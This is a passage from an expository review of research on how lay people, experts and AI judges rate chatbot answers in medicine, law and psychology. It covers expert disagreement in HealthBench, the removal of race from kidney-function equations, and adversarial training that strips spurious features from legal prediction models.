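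Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, tried to separate the qualities that lay raters respond to. They asked 191 American parents and other carers to judge answers that GPT-4o had written to questions about children's infections. GPT-4o answered each question in a brief, a formal, an evidence-based and an empathetic style. Each carer rated six answers on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, which produced 1,146 sets of ratings. The researchers then estimated how the odds of higher satisfaction changed with each extra point on one quality when the others stayed the same:

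| Quality | Change in odds per point |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | × 2.53 |
| Thoroughness (depth of detail) | × 2.15 |
| Accuracy, as the carer perceived it | × 1.81 |
| Readability and style | × 1.75 |
| Credibility | × 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | × 1.48 |
| Clarity | × 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth of coverage) | × 1.05 (not significant) |

If a carer has a 50% chance of being satisfied with an answer, an extra point for usefulness raises that chance to about 72%, and an extra point for warmth raises it to about 60%.

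The carers ranked accuracy and credibility as most important before they saw any answers. Nearly half gave warmth low importance, yet warmth and style affected their satisfaction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found a similar gap between the qualities crowd workers said they valued and the features associated with their ratings. A carer who says warmth doesn't matter may be sincere and still prefer the warmer of two equally accurate answers. But the same person supplied all the ratings for an answer, so someone who liked it may have scored it higher on everything.

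The carers' comments help explain why people sometimes seem to want longer answers and sometimes shorter ones. The carers complained most often about excessive length (120 comments), followed closely by lack of detail (116). Huang and colleagues found that people who asked for more detail usually wanted something specific, such as which symptoms should send them to a doctor, where the information came from or why the advice made sense. One carer noted that vague guidance might delay a trip to the emergency room. These are proper reasons to prefer an answer, but a reward model that learned only that people tend to prefer longer answers could favour long answers that include none of this information.

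Some carers found warmth reassuring, but 18 rejected any display of empathy from an AI model, often because it seemed insincere or made the information less believable. Carers welcomed a disclaimer reminding them to consult a doctor when the answer concerned doses or serious symptoms, but found it patronising or evasive when the answer gave basic facts. A single learned preference for or against disclaimers would therefore be wrong for many questions.

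Unlike these two studies, the survey in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) deliberately included false advice. Its 115 participants, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain, a rash and a child's fever. The chatbot's reply was accurate in ten and inaccurate in five. Some replies were worded confidently and others tentatively, and about half had a disclaimer.

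Accuracy had by far the clearest effect. People's trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate. But between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the exchange, agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate, and between 4% and 30% disagreed that accurate advice was accurate.

On average, about 31% of participants accepted the two tentatively worded errors and 17% accepted the three confident ones, which does not fit the view that confident wording makes people believe false advice. For example, 36% accepted a tentative reply that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", while 11% accepted a confident reply that heartburn is never dangerous. The exchanges covered different illnesses, so this comparison does not show that tentative wording is more persuasive. A sweeping claim, such as the one about heartburn, may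 be easier to recognise as wrong.

Participants' ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded also depended on more than its wording. The five accurate replies with tentative wording averaged about 5.3 out of 7 for confidence, while the three inaccurate replies with confident wording averaged about 4.0. Participants may have rated replies as confident partly because they believed them. If so, a rater who says they chose an answer because it "sounded confident" may have thought it sounded confident because they already trusted it.

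Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Among replies with a disclaimer, the share of people who said they would seek one ranged from about 50% for a rash to 89% for the false advice about heartburn. The wording of the disclaimers varied, everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, without asking a clinician. The study therefore gives a rough idea of how often lay people miss errors, but does not show whether physicians would have missed fewer.

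Lay people often want an expert to take responsibility for accuracy. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026), 275 Australians compared two summaries of a medical consultation, one by an AI model and one by a clinician. They strongly preferred the AI summary for its quality and empathy, and were barely better than chance at identifying it. Yet 88% said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed such summaries first. A developer who treated the participants' preference as a judgment of medical accuracy would be overinterpreting it.

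### AI judges that side with lay raters

Developers increasingly use AI models for this kind of rating, because a model can compare thousands of answers at little cost. They often check these AI judges by measuring how well they agree with people, and the result can depend on which people they choose. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4 as the judge in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*.

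The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field. Ten lay people per field, recruited through Prolific, did the same. GPT-4 made the choices twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert in the field. Its rates of agreement with the different groups were:

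| Raters | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Lay raters, diet | 80% | 76% |
| Lay raters, mental health | 80% | 76% |

With ordinary instructions, the GPT-4 judge agreed with lay raters 16 percentage points more often than with dietitians and 20 points more often than with psychologists. The difference was smaller when it was told to act as an expert. Dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and psychologists 72%, so no judge could have matched all of them. The judge's agreement with experts was 11 or 12 points lower than the experts' agreement with one another.

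The sample was very small. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 4%, as expected if the researchers counted each of the 25 questions in a field once. In that case, the difference between lay raters and experts came from four questions about diet and five about mental health, and the instruction to act as an expert changed the result on one question per group. A gap of that size in one field could easily be due to chance. The gap is more convincing because it appeared in both fields, but the evidence is weaker than the reported significance level (p < 0.0001) suggests.

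The figures also don't show how often lay raters and experts agreed with each other. If the judge matched lay raters on 80% of the diet questions and dietitians on 64%, the two human groups could have agreed on 44% to 84% of them. Their agreement would be 44% if the judge never differed from both groups on the same question, and 84% if it also differed from the dietitians whenever it differed from the lay raters.

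The experts' reasons for their choices are more informative. The experts objected to outdated or potentially harmful advice, problems that GPT-4 often failed to mention. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, and compared it to patients who arrive convinced of what they have read online. A dietitian rejected an answer that was too favourable to a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes.

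Experts also valued clarity, preferring plain language and a logical order, and several wanted shorter answers. One psychologist praised a brief reply because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4's explanations also described clarity as a strength, but they often equated a clear answer with a detailed one. GPT-4's agreement with psychologists on questions about clarity fell from 70% to 40% when it was told to act as an expert, although this comparison involved only a handful of questions.

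In their comments, the radiology experts and the psychologists both wanted simpler answers for patients, so it is doubtful that experts generally care about correctness while lay raters care about clarity. Experts and lay raters may differ more over what makes an answer clear or how much a reader can safely absorb. Szymanski and colleagues asked the lay raters only which answer was better overall, so nobody knows whether they favored detailed answers as GPT-4 did.

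The researchers suspect that GPT-4 agreed with lay raters because its developers had trained it largely on lay preferences. They did not test this, and GPT-4 and the lay raters could also have responded independently to the same features, such as length. Either way, a developer who checked GPT-4 against crowd workers would find 80% agreement and might consider it ready to grade advice about diet, but its choices would differ from a dietitian's about a third of the time. If the developer used those choices to train another model, that model would learn something closer to a lay standard, even though no lay person had rated its answers.

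GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures do not show how well today's models agree with specialists. A newer judge probably knows more about nutrition, but a developer can find out whether it applies a dietitian's standards only by comparing it with dietitians. Adding more AI judges may not help much, given the earlier evidence that models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Szymanski and colleagues recommend using AI judges to eliminate the weakest models and experts to compare the best ones. This saves expert time but works only if the AI judge keeps the answers that experts would have preferred.

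### Legal advice from a hidden source

Lay people may prefer an AI model's answer to a professional's even when the model's answer is shorter and harder to read. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on ones that people had asked on a British Reddit forum. GPT-4o answered all 18, and three lawyers each answered the questions in their own specialty.

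In the first experiment, 100 people in the United Kingdom each read nine answers from the model and nine from the lawyers. They rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. Only half of them knew who had written each answer. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 78 new people, none of whom knew who had written the answers.

| Condition | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
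|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Participants modestly preferred the model's advice in both experiments that hid the source. In the second, the preference was large enough, relative to the variation between people, that about 64% of participants would have given the model the higher average if the differences were normally distributed. When people knew the source, there was no significant difference.

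Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have rated lawyers higher when they saw the label because they thought they were supposed to. But the label is also useful information. A lawyer has qualifications and can lose a licence or be sued for negligent advice, so someone who can't check the law has good reason to consider who is giving the advice. If a developer hides the source to get unbiased ratings, raters can't take this into account. However, the evidence that the label changed participants' preference is weak (p = 0.04).

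In a third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. Their ratings would correctly rank a pair of texts, one by a lawyer and one by the model, about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants who were not told the source may therefore have had a faint idea of it, but most could not have relied on it.

The model's advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' averaged 170, so length can't explain the preference as it often does with chatbots. The model's advice was also harder to read as measured by Lix, scoring 72 to the lawyers' 57. Lix adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with more than six letters, and a score of 60 already counts as very difficult.

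The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complex language for good advice. That would be a poor reason to prefer the model's answers, since complex language does not make legal advice more reliable. People may instead have liked the model's brevity, which could be a good reason if the shorter answers contained what they needed. The experiments did not vary length and complexity separately, so the results cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. A better test would compare versions of the same legal advice that differ only in length or only in complexity.

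The question may also have favoured the model, because it asked whether people would feel confident acting on the advice, and cautious advice is easy to act on. In all three examples that the researchers print in full, the model recommended getting help from a lawyer or an advice charity. Only one of the three lawyers' answers did so, while the other two explained what the outcome would depend on. That may be more useful to someone deciding whether they have a case, but it gives them less to do next.

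Nobody in the study checked whether the advice was correct. Schneiders and colleagues considered accuracy "inconsequential" to a study of people's willingness to act, although they recommended that legal experts examine it later. Whether the preference was a mistake depends heavily on accuracy, and the printed examples give some cause for concern. One questioner said the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The model accepted this and recommended complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that the rules do not restrict its colour or material unless the property has special protection, such as in a conservation area. A homeowner who followed the model's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

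In another example, a questioner said their father had received a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated that name and described an offence of causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer thought the ticket probably came from section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of local traffic orders. The two answers describe different offences, so at least one is misleading. A lay reader would have little chance of knowing which, and might trust the model more because it used the name that seemed to be on the ticket.

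Two examples can't establish how often the model was wrong. The lawyers may also have made mistakes, and each subject had only one lawyer, whose personal style could have affected the ratings. Because no other lawyers rated the answers, the study shows what lay people prefer, but not whether lawyers would prefer something else.

### Irrelevant neuroscience in psychological explanations

In a classic experiment reported in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings and asked them to rate an explanation of each from −3 to +3. Some explanations were sound, and others were circular, merely restating the finding. Each also had a second version that mentioned the brain but added nothing to the logic, so the mention gave lay raters no good reason to rate the explanation higher.

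One item concerned our tendency to overestimate how many other people know a fact that we know. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. The extra material attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuits that scientists associate with self-knowledge.

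The raters were 81 people without training in the subject, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. But irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations much more satisfying to the untrained raters, and it had a similar effect on the students. It did not improve the experts' ratings, and they rated good explanations lower when it was included.

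The experts were better judges here, because the researchers had designed the neuroscience to be irrelevant. The untrained raters may still have had a sensible reason for their ratings. In ordinary life, people rarely add a technical detail to an explanation unless it matters, and knowing what happens in the brain often helps explain behaviour. The untrained raters took the mention of the brain as a sign of a deeper explanation, and lacked the knowledge to see that it wasn't one in these cases. Telling them why the detail was irrelevant might have changed their ratings, but it would not change a preference for plain language.

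The explanations that mentioned the brain were also longer, so length could have caused the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) examined this in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* and found that people were more satisfied by longer explanations, but that irrelevant neuroscience had an additional effect. A plain reference to the brain was as effective as technical terms. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) reproduced the effect in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, and found that neuroscience was more persuasive than equally irrelevant material from other sciences. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found a broader preference for explanations that refer to a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology.

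These replications mostly tested people without specialist training, so they support the finding about novices more strongly than the finding that experts are immune. The 48 experts in the original study also judged explanations in or near their own field. They might be as impressed as novices by an irrelevant statute in an answer about contract law.

In one of their 2015 experiments, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins showed people a good and a bad explanation side by side and asked them to choose the better one, much as developers do when they collect preference data. People generally chose correctly, except when the bad explanation mentioned neuroscience and the good one did not. If a developer collected preferences this way from lay overseers, many of their choices would be correct, but they would also consistently reward mentioning the brain.

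## Disagreement among experts and changes of professional opinion

Many of the comparisons so far measure lay overseers against a single expert standard, such as the majority choice of ten dietitians. Such a standard makes sense only if experts mostly agree and their opinion stays reasonably stable.

### Physicians' ratings in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer health questions. Physicians wrote criteria for good answers, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care, and each criterion can add or subtract up to ten points. The AI model GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check its decisions, OpenAI asked physicians to make some of the same ones.

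*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether a model's answer met a criterion. The decisions covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They said that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, and if two physicians had each said yes at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. The observed rate is lower, but still too high for one physician's decision to represent the profession's.

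The researchers then estimated where the variation in these yes-or-no decisions came from. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% remained at the level of the individual case.

The figure of 2.4% shows that a few unusually strict or lenient doctors do not cause most of the disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty also explained little, since no two specialties had significantly different rates. But two doctors can approve the same share of answers without approving the same ones. Allowing for doctors who apply particular criteria differently roughly halved the share of variance due to the criterion, which suggests that some doctors consistently differ in this way.

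Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% unexplained variance as physicians reacting differently to particular cases and individual physicians being inconsistent. This overstates the disagreement, because their statistical model does not include the quality of the answer. If both physicians agree that an answer fails a criterion that most answers meet, the case still adds to the unexplained variance. Almost all cases had exactly two physicians, so a disagreement rate of 22.5% implies that differences between physicians judging the same case make up only about 60% of the total variance.

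No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of that 60% reflects settled differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging several physicians' judgments will give a more reliable answer if the physicians are merely inconsistent, but it will hide the dispute if they hold different views.

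Missing information was one of the few things associated with more disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or left out necessary context. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases in which the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge, about the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Perhaps physicians made different assumptions about the missing details, but could agree that an answer should acknowledge gaps in medical knowledge. A developer should therefore check that experts were imagining the same patient before concluding that they disagree about whether a model may consider a patient's age. But better questions would remove only some of the disagreement, since these categories explained about 3% of its variation.

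Disagreement among physicians also limits what a comparison with an AI grader can show. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 examples and found that GPT-4.1, as the grader, agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another (F1 scores of 0.707 and 0.681). But when two physicians disagree, the grader can agree with only one of them, and its score does not show whether that physician was right.

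Written guidelines offer a partly independent check. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared 1,135 criteria from a related test, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines, using an AI model for much of the work. The guidelines supported 881 of the criteria and contradicted 28. Most of the rest concerned non-medical matters, such as formatting, or points the guidelines did not cover.

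### Experts' criteria and their scores

Experts' descriptions of their own standards may not help a model reproduce their judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, at first using a description of the expert's background and a few scored examples. They then added the criteria the expert reported using. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven experts, more accurate for one and equally accurate for the other.

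Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words. The experts also described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising their decisions. The model, which was much smaller than current chatbots, may also have made poor use of the extra text. The result is still a reason for caution when a developer asks experts to list the features a model may use, because a model that follows the list may not judge cases as those experts do.

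When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. Another 37.5% rose by one point, and the remaining 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores and are poor evidence of how often experts change their minds.

Across experts and stages of the adjustment, the model matched the exact score for technical validity 36% of the time, but for innovativeness only 4%. A single figure for how well the model matches experts would hide this difference. Lin and colleagues argue that a reader can find much of the evidence for technical validity in the proposal, while judging innovation takes outside knowledge and a view of what is valuable.

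### Experts and recipients of emotional support

Even when experts agree, their standard may differ from that of the people the model is meant to help. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three communication experts to rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts used 21 measures from four rating schemes. The researchers compared the experts' ratings with those of crowd workers and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

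The median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini's, and only 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's. The test was unequal because Gemini's instructions included an explanation of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores. The experts also co-wrote the study, and one had trained with another, which may have increased their agreement.

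Experts agreed most about visible behaviour. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, but 0.29 on whether it communicated understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 measures. In one set of conversations, experts described some replies as dismissive, such as one telling the other person that everyone wishes things were different. In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding, but no two experts disagreed in this way.

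For one of the four schemes, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of its nine measures, the crowd's ratings matched these recipients' ratings more closely than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The researchers warn that both the crowd and the recipients may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look more alike. But recipients have direct experience of whether a reply made them feel understood, which the experts lack. An expert may still have good reason to reject a reply that felt comforting, for example because it encouraged a harmful belief. Agreement among the experts cannot settle which of these standards a model should follow.

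### Junior and senior doctors

Doctors at different stages of their careers may want different things from an answer, though developers often treat everyone with a medical degree as an expert. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, tested this with AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. Eye doctors wrote 100 case descriptions and an answer to each, and AMIE answered the same cases. For each case, one resident (a doctor in specialist training), one fellow (a doctor doing further training in a subspecialty) and one consultant (a senior specialist) chose between the two answers without being told who had written them.

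Residents chose AMIE's answer in 67% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and consultants in 36%. The figure across all three groups was 52.7%. A developer's result would depend on which doctors it asked, as it would with the American physicians who discussed race.

Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents liked AMIE's comprehensive answers, while consultants preferred more focused ones. Both preferences could be legitimate, since a less experienced doctor may want a reminder of every possibility and a senior doctor may know which tests would waste a patient's time. Weaker knowledge probably doesn't explain the residents' preference, because before seeing AMIE's advice they had put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for consultants.

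There were only three doctors at each level, however, so the differences could reflect individual taste. The raters also varied in how often they changed their list of possible diagnoses after seeing AMIE's advice, from 6% of their cases to 55%. The human answer was not necessarily a senior doctor's view either, because some of the doctors who wrote the cases were senior residents.

Seniority made almost no difference in a study of advice about medicines. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used 70 questions that a German hospital's drug information service had received, nearly all from physicians. Three doctors compared the service's answers with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, an old model even then:

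| Evaluator's experience | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found an error in the physicians' answer | Found an error in ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 of 70 | 4 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
| 4 years | 68 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| 23 years | 70 of 70 | 12 of 70 | 39 of 70 |

The three doctors agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better, but much less about which answers contained errors. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.94 for preferences and 0.49 for errors. If a developer had recorded only their preferences, the most experienced doctor's labels would have looked almost the same as the beginner's, even though the experienced doctor had noticed more mistakes.

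Answer quality may explain the contrast with the eye doctors. ChatGPT made some basic mistakes, such as describing an antibiotic as a sedative and a brand of insulin as a painkiller. Doctors at any level can reject answers like that, but when both answers are competent, the choice depends more on what each doctor values. Similarly, physicians in HealthBench mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones.

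The German study had only one doctor at each level, however, so it cannot separate the effects of experience from those of personality. The evaluators also co-wrote the study and recognised ChatGPT's answers at least 69 times out of 70, so a shared distrust of AI may have contributed to their preferences.

### Lawyers who mark different facts

In law, experts can disagree about which facts matter even when they expect the same result. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One had been a case lawyer at the court, and the other was a law professor who had spent three months there as a trainee. For each article of the human rights convention allegedly violated, the lawyers predicted the outcome and highlighted the facts that supported their prediction. This produced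 76 case-article pairs.

The average kappa between the words the two lawyers marked was only 0.24. It was above 0.4 for 13 of the pairs and below zero for three. The scores are low partly because the measure is strict and compares individual words. One lawyer marked an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373, so they could have relied on the same event and still scored poorly because one highlighted more of its description.

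The instructions also left room for disagreement, because the lawyers were not told which part of Article 6, on the right to a fair trial, the applicant was relying on. Agreement was lower for this article, and for secondary complaints that the court's database had omitted and the researchers had added from the judgments. The average kappa was no higher than 0.15 for either kind of complaint, compared with at least 0.26 for the rest. The lawyers also agreed less when the statement of facts was longer. As in HealthBench, some apparent differences of professional opinion may come from missing information.

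Xu and colleagues report that lawyers agreed more about the grounds when they predicted different outcomes, and suggest that they may have chosen the same facts but interpreted them differently. But the description of how this variable was coded contradicts its name, so the figures might mean the reverse. The study therefore cannot show whether lawyers who predict the same outcome generally agree more about the grounds.

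Lawyers who mark different passages may still accept each other's reasons. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports a more direct test of this. One legal expert selected the facts that supported a violation in ten cases, and two automatic methods selected the words that had most influenced a model's prediction. A second expert then judged whether each selection supported the outcome and was enough to establish it. One automatic method's selections failed both tests in nine cases, and the other's failed both in seven. The second expert found the human selections far more sufficient. Lawyers may therefore accept one another's grounds as adequate more often than they choose the same words.

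When developers ask a lawyer which features to remove from a legal model, another lawyer might keep some of those features. It would be safer to ask the second lawyer whether each proposed removal is acceptable than to ask for a new list and treat every difference as an objection.

Legal opinion also changes over time. The two lawyers agreed more about the relevant facts in cases where the judges had been divided. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have been unsettled when the court decided those cases but settled by the time the lawyers read them. If so, the date of an expert's judgment can matter as much as the choice of expert.

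### Race in estimates of kidney function

The clearest example of a change in professional opinion concerns the formula doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. The best measure is the glomerular filtration rate, roughly the number of millilitres of blood plasma the kidneys filter in a minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood that comes mainly from muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level suggests they are working poorly, but muscular people may have a high level even if their kidneys are healthy.

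Researchers therefore included features such as age and sex, which partly stand in for muscle mass. The influential MDRD equation, from 1999, also included race. Its developers studied 1,628 patients, of whom 187 were Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* notes that study staff assigned each patient's race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. In these data, Black patients had better measured kidney function on average than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the equation multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.18.

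In the versions that came into general use, the race term raised a Black patient's estimate by 21.2% under MDRD and 15.9% under a later equation from 2009, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. An estimate below 60 lasting at least three months is one of the standard signs of chronic kidney disease. If the 2009 equation gave a white patient an estimate of 55, a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine would get about 64 and might not be diagnosed.

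The race term also affected access to transplants. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that patients in the United States can start accumulating waiting time once their filtration rate falls below 20. With the 2009 equation, a white patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same results would have an estimate of about 21 and would not qualify. The Black patient's kidneys would have to deteriorate until the estimate without the race term was about 17.

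In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force compared possible approaches on accuracy, test availability, ease of adoption, the diversity of the patients studied, the consequences for care and how well each approach served patients. In 2021 the task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new creatinine equation fitted without race.

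Supporters of the change argue that race is a social category and a poor substitute for information about a patient's body. The old equations applied the same increase to every Black patient, including those with little muscle. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes a review of 12 studies which found that the equations worked less well in African and Asian populations than in North America, Europe and Australia. It is therefore doubtful that an average difference among American patients could serve as a general rule about race.

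Williams (2023) defends the old approach in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, arguing that it corrected for a real difference in average creatinine, so that Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function received the same treatment recommendations. A single equation for both groups has to be a compromise, which lowers estimates for Black patients and raises them for everyone else. Williams cites a projection that the new formula would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults.

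Much of this dispute is factual. If the old equation overestimated the kidney function of Black patients, it delayed their care. If it was accurate on average, the new equation makes some Black patients look sicker than they are and some other patients look healthier. Direct measurements can show which equation is closer for each group, but people must still decide which errors are worse. A missed early diagnosis may delay treatment, while an overestimate near the transplant threshold can add years to a patient's wait. A lower estimate can also do harm, because doctors rely on these estimates when limiting the doses of some drugs.

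A better measurement could make part of this choice unnecessary. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine, and some specialists have proposed using it to confirm the estimate. Others have suggested telling patients that the formula uses race and letting them decline to identify theirs. Many Americans mind a doctor using their race mainly when the doctor has not asked. This proposal would address their objection, but it would not make the formula more accurate.

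In June 2022 the US transplant network required hospitals to use a kidney function equation that omits race for new patients on the waiting list. Hospitals also had to correct the waiting times of Black patients who were already on it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 patients at one hospital were eligible for a correction. By April 2024, 109 of them had received one, gaining an average of 2.7 years of waiting time. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to prove when they would have qualified.

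### A past consensus in a new model

Suppose a developer had trained a model in 2019 to detect kidney disease from hospital records. Most of those records would have contained no direct measurement of kidney function, only an estimate from a formula that adjusted for race. The model would have learned from its labels that a Black patient needed a higher creatinine level to count as ill. It would probably have done well in testing, because the test labels came from the same formula. A kidney specialist who checked its reasoning that year might have approved of its use of race.

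Two years later, the same model would have contradicted the profession's recommendation. Deleting race from its inputs would not have fully corrected it, because the old formula would still have shaped the labels, and the model might have reproduced the formula's effect through features correlated with race. The developer would have had to recalculate the labels from the original creatinine results and retrain the model.

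Large projects can keep old standards for practical reasons. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* notes that the 2021 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates rates of illness around the world, used the 2009 kidney equation as its reference and adjusted data from other equations to match. A common reference makes results easier to compare, but anyone who trains a model on those results also adopts the 2009 equation.

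The patients without laboratory records show why developers should keep the original measurements, the date of each expert judgment and the standard the expert applied. Preference data is particularly hard to correct, because it would not show whether a kidney specialist who preferred answer A in 2019 relied on the race term.

Treating the latest consensus as final would repeat the mistake. The task force weighed accuracy against the consequences for patients, and better tests or new evidence about those consequences could change the balance again. Other parts of medicine are still revising their formulas. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from tools based on race. A model trained on records from several of these fields could therefore learn to treat race as a legitimate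 reason in one field and an illegitimate one in another, only because the fields changed their standards at different times.

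## Experiments that remove features judged illegitimate

Deleting a forbidden feature from a model's input is often not enough to stop the model from using it, as with race in the kidney example. Several research teams have therefore built the prohibition into the model's training or altered its internal workings. Removing the feature usually lowers accuracy when it correlates with the right answer in both the training and test cases, but can raise accuracy when that correlation does not hold in the test cases.

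### Words that a court expert ruled out

Santosh and colleagues wanted a quick way to apply a lawyer's knowledge to their models of the European Court of Human Rights. A lawyer would have needed a long time to mark the relevant passages in thousands of cases, so they asked one to judge individual words instead.

They began with decision trees, simple models that classify a case by checking, one at a time, whether particular words appear in it. Each tree could make only three checks in a row, so it had to use highly predictive words. The researchers recorded these words, deleted them from the text, trained new trees and repeated the process. An expert on the court, who co-wrote the study, then sorted the words into spurious and legally genuine ones. For predicting whether the court had found any violation, the spurious words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising",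 "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". "Represented" appeared in 68% of the training cases without a violation and only 17% of those with one.

The expert kept a word if a lawyer could use it on its own in legal reasoning. This test led her to some decisions that a lay overseer would probably not have made. She ruled out "religious" because restrictions on religion can come up under several articles of the human rights convention, and the word does not indicate the content of any of them. In a case about religious freedom, she considered "freedom" the relevant word. For other tasks, the words she ruled out included "arrested", "detained" and "damage". Another lawyer might have kept some of these, since a model processes words in context.

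The final step was adversarial training, which pushes a model to discard chosen information. One part of the model turned the text into a set of numbers, and another part predicted the outcome from those numbers. The researchers added further small models, called discriminators, that tried to work out from the same numbers which spurious words the text contained, which state was accused and how long the text was. The discriminators learned to guess as well as they could. The part that produced the numbers learned to minimise:

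error in predicting the outcome − λ × (errors of the discriminators)

Because of the minus sign, the model does better when the discriminators do worse. If a discriminator can detect from the model's numbers that "represented" appeared, its error is small and little is subtracted. Discarding that information lowers the total, unless it makes predictions of the outcome much worse. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the model will give up to discard it. A model that defeats these discriminators may still hold the information in a form that a different discriminator could recover.

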